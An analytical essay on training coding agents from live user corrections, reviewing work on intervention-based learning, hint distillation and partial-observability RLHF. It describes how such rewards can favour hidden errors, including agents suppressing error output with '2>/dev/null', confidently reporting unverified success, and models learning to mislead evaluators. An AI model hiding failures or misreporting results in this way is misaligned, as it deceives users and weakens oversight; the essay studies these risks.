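GitHub describes its use of interaction data in much less detail. Besides accepted outputs and ratings, the data includes comments and documentation that users write, file names, repository structure and how users navigate the repository. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored code, but it can use private code that Copilot processes while someone is working, unless that person has opted out. GitHub may share the data with its parent company, Microsoft, but not with outside providers of AI models. It also announced that it would start using data from its own employees.

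GitHub promises more accurate and secure suggestions and better detection of bugs before release. As evidence, it cites the higher acceptance rate from the trial with Microsoft employees. But an acceptance rate can rise by 28% while the number of accepted suggestions stays flat, as Tab's figures illustrate, and GitHub doesn't mention whether Copilot showed more or fewer suggestions. Copilot can also withhold suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues report that the company added a minimal version of their filter to Copilot after they presented their work at GitHub.

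It's also unclear whether GitHub turns these reactions into rewards. A company can instead train its model to imitate accepted code, as it does with code from public repositories. This amounts to a reward of 1 for whatever users accepted and 0 for everything else, so the model learns nothing from rejected suggestions. Imitation gives the model less reason to break tool calls or ask needless questions, because there are no penalties to avoid, but the model still copies errors that users missed when they accepted the code.

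Anthropic's data policies leave the same question open. Users can find out whether Anthropic may train on a Claude Code session, but not whether pressing Esc to interrupt the model counts as negative feedback in training.

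## Corrections used as penalties and corrections used as instructions

When a user tells a coding agent "you should have checked the file first", a company can use the message for training in two ways. It can give the agent's last action a reward of −1, or it can use the content of the message, which is that the agent should have read the file before editing it. The *evaluative signal* is the part of a user's reaction that conveys only how good the action was, and the *directive signal* is the part that conveys what the agent should have done instead. Pressing Esc conveys almost only the evaluative signal, while rewriting a line by hand conveys both. Cursor's live training turns users' reactions into rewards, so it appears to use only the evaluative signal.

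A penalty makes the wrong action less likely but doesn't identify the right one. Suppose an agent edits a function straight away with probability 60%, reads the file first with probability 30%, and deletes the function with probability 10%. It edits, the user objects, and the agent is trained with a small update using a reward of −1. In a simple model where each action has its own adjustable score, for every percentage point that editing loses, reading gains about 0.85 and deleting gains about 0.15, although nobody suggested deleting anything. An instruction to check the file first would favour only reading.

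Users don't react to most of an agent's actions, so every training method must also assign a value to uncorrected steps. That value determines whether the agent gains anything from a mistake the user fails to notice.

### Copying the person or avoiding the interruption

Robotics researchers faced this choice long before coding agents existed. In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method from 2011, the robot acts, a human expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches, and the robot trains to imitate the expert. This covers every step but takes the expert a lot of work. A later variant, HG-DAgger, lets the expert watch and take over when they see fit. The robot trains to imitate what the expert did while in control, and the steps before the takeover are left out of its training data.

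Imitation learning is limited by the skill of the person being imitated. *RLIF* (2023) describes a method that instead uses the expert's decision to intervene as the reward, which is −1 when the expert takes over and 0 otherwise. The method needs no hand-written reward function and doesn't rely heavily on the expert being good at the task, but it works only if the expert steps in more often when the robot is doing badly. Someone who takes over at the right moments and then drives clumsily can therefore train a robot well with RLIF but not with HG-DAgger.

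This is a strong argument for training agents to minimise corrections, and it also applies to programming. A user can see that an invoice has the wrong date without knowing which line of code to change. The user's objection is sound, but an agent that copied their attempted repair could make the code worse. Interruptions also take up the user's time, so reducing them is useful even when the work is no better.

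Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, credits intervention-based methods with improvements in sample efficiency and safety, but criticises them for often penalising every intervention equally. His group's alternative, MILE, models when a person chooses to step in:

$$p(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\Phi\left(\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\left[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') - c\right]\right)\right]$$

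Here a is the action the person has in mind, and a′ is the action they expect from the robot, based on π̂, their mental picture of it. Q is the value of an action in situation s, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If the person's own action is worth 2 more than the one they expect from the robot, and c is 1, they intervene with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If they expect the robot to take an equally good action, the difference is 0 and the probability falls to Φ(−1), or 16%.

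The formula depends on what the person expects the robot to do, so the probability of an intervention can stay at 16% while the robot makes a serious mistake. The probability also falls when c rises, for example when stopping the agent would throw away an hour of work. MILE treats the absence of an intervention as implicit approval, but only when the person is present and able to intervene. A programmer who leaves an agent running in auto mode and goes to lunch doesn't meet that condition.

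### A case where fewer corrections meant better work

The best experimental support for minimising corrections comes from a game in which people watched the agent's every move. In Suhr and Artzi's *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, a human leader typed instructions to an agent collecting cards in a 3D world and pressed buttons to mark its behaviour as good or bad while it moved. The reward for each action was positive or negative depending on the button presses between that action and the next, after allowing 0.2 seconds for human reaction time.

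About 63% of actions got a reward this way. An action without one usually received the reward of the next rewarded action if that came within eight steps, which raised the share to 82%. The remaining actions produced no training example, so a user's silence alone never counted as praise.

Over eleven rounds of deployment and retraining, covering 46,573 instructions, negative feedback fell from 10.1% to 4.7% of actions, and the share of instructions that users aborted fell from 15.2% to 8.7%. Paid annotators watched replays and judged whether the agent had done what it was told. Its accuracy in their judgment rose from 66.7% to 82.1%.

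That measure isn't fully independent of the users' reactions, because Suhr and Artzi counted every aborted instruction as a failure. If the adjustment multiplies accuracy by the share of instructions that users let finish, accuracy on the finished instructions still rose from about 79% to 90%. To check whether people had merely become better at giving instructions, the researchers ran the first and last agents at the same time with the same pool of users. The last agent scored 83.6% and the first 70.4%. They attribute about a fifth of the improvement to users adapting.

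The penalties contributed to this. In a second experiment, a version that discarded all negative feedback reached 76.8% accuracy in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for the version that kept it. However, one kind of error did not decline in the long experiment. The agent carried out 5.8% of instructions with unnecessary steps in the first round and 6.3% in the last. Unnecessary steps are probably harder to object to, since each one looks harmless and the agent still ends up in the right place.

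The falling rate of corrections was therefore a real sign of progress in this game, where mistakes appeared on the screen within seconds. A programmer who receives the changes from forty actions may miss mistakes more easily, so a falling rate of corrections would be weaker evidence of progress.

### Getting a score and a hint from the same reply

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that uses both signals. It trains the model behind agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people use them. Each turn goes through these steps:

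1. The agent acts, and the system waits for what happens next, which is either the user's reply or the output of a tool.
2. A judge model reads the action and what followed, and votes +1, 0 or −1. If there are several votes, the majority becomes the reward.
3. The judge decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. If so, it writes a few candidate hints of one to three sentences.
4. The system adds a hint to the original prompt and calculates how likely the same model would now be to produce each token of its answer. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the model without it is the student.
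5. Training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities and applies the reward from step 2.

The last step combines two losses for each token i:

$$L_i = \lambda_s L_i^{\text{score}} + \lambda_h L_i^{\text{hint}}$$

The score loss is ordinary reinforcement learning from the judge's vote. The hint loss teaches the content of the hint, a technique called on-policy distillation. The weights λ_s and λ_h are both 1 by default. For each of the student's four likeliest tokens v, the distillation part computes a push

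$$A_v = w_v \cdot \text{clip}\left(\log \pi_T(v) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(v),\, -C,\, C\right)$$

where π_T is the teacher, π_old is the student before the update, and w_v is the student's own probability for v relative to the other three tokens. A positive push makes the token more likely. The clip limits the difference to between −C and C, with C = 1 for personal agents.

If each action in the earlier example is one token, the student gives editing a probability of 60%, reading 30% and deleting 10%. With the hint "check the file before editing it", the teacher might give them 10%, 85% and 5%. The log differences between teacher and student are −1.79, 1.04 and −0.69, and clipping changes the first two to −1 and 1. Multiplying by the student's probabilities gives pushes of −0.6 for editing, 0.3 for reading and −0.07 for deleting. Unlike the bare penalty, the hint also makes deleting less likely.

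Clipping keeps one odd hint from distorting the model. For the same reason, the system chooses the hint whose teacher agrees most with the student about which tokens are likely. Both probably weaken the corrections that differ most from what the model would have done, which may be the ones it most needs.

Cursor used nearly the same technique for Composer 2.5 to help with credit assignment, since one task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In Cursor's example, an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the bad call hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at the point of the bad call, uses the model with the reminder as the teacher, and updates the student for that turn only. The usual reward for the whole task still applies. This is more precise than Cursor's earlier penalty for broken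 tool calls, because the reminder also makes the student more likely to choose a valid tool.

Cursor constructs these hints itself, and its post does not link them to users' messages. Cursor applied the method to coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but did not publish a separate measurement of how much the method helped.

### How much the words of a correction add

Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw-RL on three users simulated by a language model, all working with school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted comments with warm phrases such as "well done!". The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to satisfy a user three sessions in a row, each time before the user had mentioned the preference in that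 session.

| Training signal | Sessions needed, all three users training one model | Sessions needed, one model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool that leaves the model unchanged | 14.5 | 15.1 |

When users shared a model, it learned about twice as fast from scores alone as from hints alone. Wang and colleagues explain that every clear reaction yields a score but only some replies contain a usable hint. Adding hints to scores helped both with a shared model and with one model per user, though in the second case the combination did no better than the memory tool. Hint quality also matters. In a test with a larger model, scores plus randomly chosen hints took 16.1 sessions, slightly worse than the 15.8 for scores alone.

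Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million real ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of the messages were further attempts at the same request that included feedback, while only 1.25% were praise, so a method that learned only from praise would have had very little data.

When a message contained feedback, Jin and colleagues had a small Llama model rewrite the answer accordingly. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite y⁺ to the original y⁻ by maximising

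$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, β controls how sharply the model learns the preference, and σ is the logistic function. The model also received a summary of the user's past preferences, which the formula omits. Training aims to make the rewrite more likely relative to the original, so the correction still works partly as a penalty on the original.

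A judge model compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained Llama model won 32.5% of comparisons and the trained one won 52.0%. Jin and colleagues also trained a version on answers the model had redone without seeing the complaint or its first attempt, and that version won 46.3%. So roughly 30% of the improvement comes from the users' words, and most of the rest comes from having the model try again and keeping the better answers.

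Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. On conversations like those in WildChat, training improved the win rate by about 23 points with this filtering and by 2.5 points without it. Some of the noise in the data may come from the study's design. Users had been reacting to ChatGPT's answers, but Jin and colleagues replaced those answers with new ones from Llama, so a complaint could be attached to an answer that didn't deserve it.

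For each request that drew no feedback, Jin and colleagues sampled 64 answers, had a reward model score them based on what that user usually preferred, and trained on the best and worst, rather than assuming that the user was satisfied. This version won 51.3% of comparisons, almost as many as the rewrites.

The researchers also tested corrections on reasoning, but with simulated users. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, so the simulated users never missed an error. The simulated user then wrote something like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", which locates the mistake without fixing it. Training on rewrites of these solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

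### What an uncorrected step is worth

The methods differ most in how they treat a step that nobody corrected:

| Method | After a correction | When nobody corrects the step |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The robot imitates the person's actions | No effect |
| RLIF | Reward of −1 | Reward of 0, the highest available |
| MILE | The person's action counts as better than the one they expected | Counts as approval if the person could have intervened |
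| Card game of Suhr and Artzi | Reward of −1 | No effect, or the reward of a later action |
| OpenClaw-RL | Reward of −1, plus a hint if the reply contains one | Often a reward of +1 |
| Rewrites of Jin and colleagues | The rewrite becomes more likely relative to the original | No effect |
| Composer 2.5 hints | The turn moves towards what the model would do with the hint | No hint, but the reward for the whole task applies |

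OpenClaw-RL gives +1 so often because its instructions tell the judge to count an action as good if the user "moves on" or says thanks, or if a tool runs without an error. In the invoice session, the nine-hour edit changed the file successfully, so the judge would probably have voted +1 before the programmer saw it.

Such a reward favors any output that users don't correct. In the earlier example of a customer whose time zone is missing, suppose the agent writes code that handles the gap properly 50% of the time, code that stops with an error 30% of the time, and code that silently assumes Tokyo time 20% of the time. Users object to every crash but never notice the wrong dates.

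A penalty for each complaint eventually eliminates the crashes. The proper code and the Tokyo code get the same reward, so the training doesn't favour the proper code. If their ratio stays the same, the agent ends up writing proper code 71% of the time and Tokyo code 29% of the time. With instructions, each user who sees a crash tells the agent to look up the customer's country. If proper code replaces all the crashing code, the agent writes proper code 80% of the time and Tokyo code 20% of the time.

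Users see no errors in either case, so the correction rate is zero. But the penalty has increased hidden errors by almost half, while the instructions have left them unchanged. Using corrections as instructions doesn't reward the agent for hiding mistakes, but it also can't fix mistakes that no user points out.

The advantage is smaller in practice, because methods that use instructions rarely use them alone. OpenClaw-RL also trains on the judge's scores, which can still reward the Tokyo code. Composer uses hints in addition to the task reward. Even Jin and colleagues, who train on rewrites, pair them with the criticised answers and make those answers less likely. Answers with unnoticed mistakes never appear as the rejected half of a pair, so they are not penalised in this way.

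Users can also ask for a hidden error without meaning to. Someone who sees the crash may type "just make it stop crashing", and the shortest way to comply is to assume Tokyo time. A judge could turn that message into the hint "handle missing time zones without raising an error", and the directive part of the training would teach the mistake directly.

None of these experiments compared penalties with instructions on errors that users tend to miss. The leaders in the card game could see every move, and OpenClaw-RL's simulated users cared about style, which is easy to see. The experiments support using both signals to learn faster. The claim that instructions create less pressure towards hidden errors is based on how the rewards are structured, and nobody has yet measured it with real users.

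### When the user's correction is wrong

Another weakness of instructions is that the user may be mistaken. User edits are common. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. They built the SWE-Touch test to see what agents do when such a change conflicts with the task.

The evaluation uses real bug reports from open-source projects, each with tests that show whether the bug is gone. A separate coding agent writes a small, plausible edit, about seven lines on average, that prevents the fix from working. Tan and colleagues kept an edit only if the known correct fix passed the tests on its own and failed once they added the edit. When the agent being tested reaches the relevant code, the system inserts the edit and sends a message presenting it as the user's change. It may do this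 up to three times.

Across nine models and 200 tasks, the share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, or about 15 tasks per model. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Small edits that did not conflict with the task made almost no difference, so the drop wasn't simply due to someone else changing the files.

Tan and colleagues then examined the runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the agent left the user's conflicting code in place. This figure covers only those failed runs, not all runs. Models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures, but in 37.9% it replaced that code with something else that was wrong.

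Deference to the user doesn't explain all of this. When the researchers sent four of the models the message without the edit, the share of solved tasks changed by −2 to +3 points. When they made the edit without a message, the share fell by 1 to 9.5 points. Some agents apparently never noticed that the code had changed. The researchers also designed the edits to cause failure, so the 7.7 points don't estimate how much harm real users do. A real user who changes the code may have changed their mind about the task, in which case the agent should keep the edit.

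Still, the usual training signals would probably make agents worse at this. If an agent removes a user's faulty edit, the user may well ask for it back, and the judge in OpenClaw-RL scores a request for changes as −1. If the agent keeps the edit and the user moves on, the agent gets +1. HG-DAgger-style imitation would go further and train the model to write the faulty edit itself.

Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison a model that trains on them directly, and they call for stronger filtering. Jin and colleagues propose one such filter, but it only works if the reward model detects that the user's suggestion made the answer worse. For code, a developer could run the project's tests with and without the user's edit before training on it. That would catch the edits in SWE-Touch, which fail known tests by design, but not a wrong assumption that no test covers, such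 as using Tokyo time for every customer.

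## Why a lower correction rate can mean hidden errors

A *visible error* is a mistake the user is likely to notice before the reward becomes final, and a *hidden error* is one the user doesn't notice before then. An error can be hidden even if the model doesn't conceal it. The agent that added nine hours to every invoice made a change the programmer could read, and she approved it because she had no reason to think about Chicago. The error would have been visible if the feedback window had stayed open until the customer in Chicago complained.

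### What the correction rate combines

The correction rate c depends on four quantities:

$$c = e \cdot n \cdot a + f$$

Here e is the share of tasks with an error, n is the chance that the user notices the error before the reward is final, and a is the chance that a user who notices it corrects or stops the agent. The last term, f, is the share of tasks in which the user corrects work that was right, perhaps because they changed their mind.

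Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and makes a mistake in 20 of them. Users notice half of the mistakes and act on 80% of those they notice. Leaving f aside, two quite different changes to the agent would halve the number of corrections:

| | Original agent | Makes half as many errors | Users notice half as many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Errors users notice | 10 | 5 | 5 |
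| Corrections | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Uncorrected errors | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| Reward at −1 per correction | −8 | −4 | −4 |

Both changed agents get the same reward, although one leaves 6 errors in the code and the other leaves 16. Fifteen of those 16 are hidden errors, and a user noticed the other but let it pass.

An agent can also lose reward by being more open about its work. Suppose it still makes 20 errors but marks doubtful code so clearly that users notice all of them. Users now correct 16 of the errors and leave 4. The penalty doubles, even though two thirds fewer errors remain in the code.

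The formula multiplies e, n and a, so cutting any one of them by 10% has the same effect on the reward. Training will tend to change whichever is easiest for the model to change, which isn't necessarily n. For a capable model, the easiest way to avoid a complaint may well be to read one more file before editing, in which case the reward works as intended.

The f term can change while the other terms stay the same. If users correct 5% of the 80 tasks that the agent got right, the original agent gets 12 corrections instead of 8. An agent that learns which variable names its user prefers could avoid those 4 extra corrections, lowering the correction rate by a third. The user benefits, but the code contains as many errors as before.

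Some errors are also easier to notice than others. Suppose that 10 of the 20 errors are crashes, which users notice 90% of the time, and 10 are wrong results, which they notice 10% of the time. Users still notice half of the errors and make 8 corrections. If training removes every crash and doesn't affect the wrong results, corrections fall by 90%, from 8 to 0.8. Total errors fall by only half, and uncorrected errors fall from 12 to 9.2. The agent has improved much less than the drop in corrections suggests, even though it hasn't learned to hide anything.

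### Six routes to a lower rate

| Route | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | The agent looks up each customer's time zone before it changes the invoice code | e falls |
| Fewer attempts | The agent fixes the easy half of a bug report and asks a question about the rest | e falls because the agent does less |
| Less visible errors | A payment service fails, and the agent's code returns an empty list instead of stopping, so the sales report runs with rows missing | n falls |
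| Errors that surface late | In July, the agent fixes Chicago's clock at five hours behind universal time, which is wrong from November | n falls, because the window has closed |
| Persuaded users | The agent tests the invoice code with a Japanese customer only, the test passes, and it reports that all dates are now right | n falls, and so may a |
| Users who stop checking or leave | After twenty good changes, a programmer approves the next one unread, while another cancels the subscription | n falls, or the user's corrections disappear from the data |

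Of these six ways to lower the correction rate, only making fewer errors is a clear improvement. Making fewer attempts, as Composer did by asking clarifying questions, at least shows up in a count of edits. The other four leave the errors in the code.

Software errors are often found late. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes research in which developers with AI tools released more software but also worked longer hours and fixed problems after the code went live. Such fixes probably come after the feedback window closes.

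An agent can persuade a user simply by reporting success with confidence. Baumann and colleagues give an example from their logs in which the agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. If the user had accepted the report without checking, they would have appeared satisfied in the log.

People stop checking an agent's work because checking no longer seems useful. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of AI tools for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Relying on past successes this way can be a sensible use of attention, but it makes users less likely to notice the agent's next mistake.

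Other users never correct the agent. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of people who use conversational AI systems, found that inexperienced users often abandoned a conversation without giving feedback because they didn't know they could. If the most dissatisfied users leave the product, the correction rate can fall even when the agent doesn't change. For example, if 20 of 100 equally active users correct 30% of their tasks and the other 80 correct 5%, the overall rate is 10%. It drops to 5% once those 20 users leave.

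Users who do notice an error may leave it uncorrected if fixing it takes effort. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, found that developers were most likely to take over from the agent when it had done more than they asked. They took over in 13.3% of those episodes, probably because clicking an undo button is easier than describing in a prompt what to roll back. A correction signal will therefore tend to overcount errors that are easy to undo.

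### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem mathematically for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to produce outputs with higher predicted reward. Earlier theory assumed these people see everything the agent does. *Partial observability* means they see only part of it. For example, a programmer may read the agent's summary and the changed lines but not the thousands of lines of terminal output.

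The person has to guess the rest. Let s be everything that happened in a session, O(s) the part the person sees, and G(s) what the session was really worth to them. The person has beliefs B about which sessions could have produced what they see, and they judge by the average value of those possibilities:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\left[G(s')\right]$$

Ordinary RLHF treats this judgement as the true value, so it trains the agent to maximise how good its work looks. For some sessions the person's estimate is too high, and for others it is too low. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one that would really serve the person best:

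- *Deceptive inflation*: people overestimate the policy's sessions by more on average than they overestimate the reference policy's, and its sessions look better to them.
- *Overjustification*: people underestimate the policy's sessions by less on average, but its sessions are really worse.

These definitions compare how the model's work appears with its actual results, and don't depend on what the model intends. Overjustification is the less obvious of the two, since giving people a more accurate picture is usually good. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. A coding agent might do something similar by running the full test suite after every small edit while the user waits.

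Their main theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the person sees. If RLHF favours a policy that isn't the best, and rules out the one that is, then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because a policy's average apparent value equals its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The favoured policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so it must have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate. Deceptive inflation is a larger overestimate combined with a higher apparent value, and overjustification is a smaller underestimate combined with a lower true value.

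### When hiding an error pays

Lang and colleagues' main example is an agent that installs software from a terminal. It first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The person sees only the log, so the agent can hide a command's error messages by appending `2>/dev/null`, which discards them.

| What happens | True value | What the log shows |
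|---|---|---|
| The agent installs the drivers and stops | 1 | The drivers are in place |
| The CUDA installation succeeds | 11 | The drivers and CUDA are in place |
| The CUDA installation fails, with normal logging | −4 | The drivers are in place, then an error |
| The CUDA installation fails, with the error discarded | −4 − r | The drivers are in place |

The number r is how much more the person dislikes a hidden failure than an open one. A hidden failure produces the same log as an agent that installed the drivers and stopped. Let p be the person's suspicion, on seeing that log, that it conceals a failure. They value the log at 1 − p(5 + r), while a log with an error is worth −4 to them. Hiding the error therefore looks better when

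$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

The 5 is how much worse an open failure is than stopping after the drivers, and 5 + r is how much worse a hidden failure is. If r is 1, hiding is worthwhile unless the person's suspicion exceeds 83%. If a hidden failure is ten times as bad for them as an open one, hiding stops being worthwhile once their suspicion exceeds 10%.

Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, r is 1 and the person's suspicion is 50%. Installing with normal logging is worth 3.5 on average. Discarding the errors is worth 3.0 but looks worth 4.5 to the person, so RLHF teaches the agent to discard them, an example of deceptive inflation.

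More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1. A person with 90% suspicion reads the resulting log as a probable cover-up and values it at −4.4. Trying the installation with normal logging is worth −2.5, which is higher, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail in order to prove that it isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification.

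In a second example, the agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a mathematics library whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. Suppose NumPy installs successfully half the time and the person slightly dislikes long logs. If the person thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a silent log means success, the agent learns to skip NumPy. If the person is less trusting, the agent learns to print a long log despite the person's dislike. A company that counts a user's silence as satisfaction is in much the same position as the trusting person.

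Lang and colleagues checked these predictions with a simulated person in the same small examples. In the CUDA example, the trained agent switched between hiding errors and logging normally exactly where the formula predicted. Training on the same choices with a correct model of what the person could see and believe produced the best policy in three of four cases. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without the suppression, so the feedback couldn't show which one the person preferred.

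The theory simplifies real use by assuming that a user's suspicion stays fixed, whereas real users who discover one hidden failure may become more suspicious. If users knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would match. The theory also ignores the fact that hiding errors can hurt the agent's own work. A coding agent normally reads its own terminal output, so if it discards an error message, it can't respond to it. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, agents corrected about 20% of their operational errors, such as wrong file paths and malformed commands, without help from the developer, probably because the terminal shows these errors immediately.

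However, Lang and colleagues leave out agents that describe their own results to the user. Coding agents do this at the end of nearly every task, so they can influence what the user believes in more ways than the agent in the example can. Lang and colleagues also cite experiments in which trained language models learned to mislead evaluators.

A reward based on live corrections removes one more safeguard. The threshold falls as r rises, so a strong dislike of hidden failures protects the person. A flat penalty of −1 per correction has no equivalent of r. The agent gets the same −1 for an error that the user discovers behind a clean log as for one it reported openly, and no penalty if the user never finds the error. Less noticeable errors are therefore always penalized less on average, provided users are equally likely to act once they notice.

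### When fewer corrections do mean fewer errors

Lowering the correction rate is a good way to lower the error rate if the agent can influence only the number of errors. In terms of the formula, that requires several things to hold:

- The agent can't affect what users notice, either by changing how an error looks or by replacing noticeable errors with less noticeable ones.
- The chance that users act on an error they have noticed stays the same.
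- The agent attempts the same tasks as before.
- The same kinds of users keep using the product and keep checking with the same care.
- Users correct sound work as often as before.

The first condition is the most demanding. The other conditions would still allow an agent to change which errors it makes. Splitting errors into kinds, numbered k, shows why this matters:

$$c = \sum_k e_k n_k a_k + f$$

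If users notice 90% of crashes and 10% of wrong results, and are equally likely to correct either kind once they notice it, training penalizes one crash as much as nine wrong results on average. It would then favor an agent that produces eight more wrong results over one that crashes one more time.

The card game of Suhr and Artzi came close to meeting the first condition, because the leader watched each move on the screen. Some programming errors come close too. Anyone who runs a program that won't start is likely to notice, so a fall in complaints about such programs is good evidence that the agent writes fewer of them. A fall in total complaints is weaker evidence, because the total also covers errors that users rarely see.

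### How often people notice errors in agents' code

Live logs contain only the errors that users noticed, so they can't be used to measure how often users notice errors. Researchers have to plant errors or wait for missed ones to be discovered.

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it failed the automatic checks that participants had to pass before submitting, with a comment that identified the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but violated a requirement. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

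Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 errors that had passed the checks. In 65 of the 71 cases, they checked the code further, such as by running an example or asking the agent to look again. But their targeted checks produced evidence that could expose the error in only 35 cases, and they misread that evidence in five of them. They recognised the error in the other 30 and fixed 26 of those. They fixed two more errors by other means.

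One planted error shows how easily a check can miss a mistake. The agent was asked to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test that charges a member and refunds the same amount would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Three quarters of participants fixed this error, but only 8% fixed the one in a task about conflicts.

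That variation is a problem for the first condition above. If an agent made the same number of mistakes but they shifted from the refund kind to the conflicts kind, these participants would fix almost 90% fewer of them. The difference in correction rates would distort a reward even when averaged over all tasks. Participants had to resolve visible failures to finish, so those errors almost certainly led to corrections. A flat penalty for each correction would therefore weigh a visible error about two and a half times as heavily as one that had passed the checks.

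Asking the users wouldn't have revealed the missed errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where the error remained (79%), participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed an error as when they had fixed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. A thumbs-up on a single session would probably be more like the confidence rating. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though fixing an error itself takes time.

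Skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of these errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern implies that a tool could lower its correction rate just by attracting less skilled users. Real tools gain new users all the time, so the condition that users stay the same often isn't met.

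Participants' alertness also seemed to depend on the agent's recent mistakes. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task immediately before had a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this holds up, an agent that stops making visible errors also stops reminding users to check for hidden ones, so n falls as a side effect of real improvement. The evidence is thin, because the 11 cases came from only six people. Across all task orders, participants fixed 40% of hidden errors after a visible failure and 39% before one.

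Learning about missed errors may help more. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out, and the share of errors fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants didn't check more often in the second round, but they chose more relevant tests and interpreted the results better. Some of the gain may come from practice, and one participant said the feedback had made them suspect a trap. Programmers at work rarely learn so quickly which errors they missed.

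The 39% could be too high or too low for ordinary work. The participants reviewed one short function at a time and knew the checks were incomplete, which should have made errors easier to find than in a change that spans many files. But the researchers had chosen subtle errors, and participants had little at stake. One said they would have checked more carefully on a serious task.

Surveys of developers also support this, although they measure worry rather than missed errors. In *Hedwig*'s survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, and 12 feared losing their understanding of their own code. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools and so has a commercial interest in the results, found that 61% of developers agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, according to ITPro. In the same survey, 38% said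 that reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's.

*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, an essay on spinellis.gr, offers a plausible explanation. Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail, but once an agent's change has passed the automatic tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding the code around it.

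Other AI models may notice some of what people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested how well AI reviewers find bugs in proposed software changes. Claude Opus 5's top five findings covered 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change was added to the project, and 64.2% of the bugs that people found only afterwards. AI reviewers' overall detection rate rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July. They did worse on large industrial codebases, and people and AI reviewers tended to catch different bugs.

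The 64.2% detection rate matters most here because it covers bugs that human reviewers had missed. An AI reviewer could have exposed nearly two thirds of them early enough to affect a reward, although each list of five findings may also contain false alarms. The benchmark includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, so its detection rates don't cover errors still undiscovered.

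## The comparison with sycophancy and the experiments behind it

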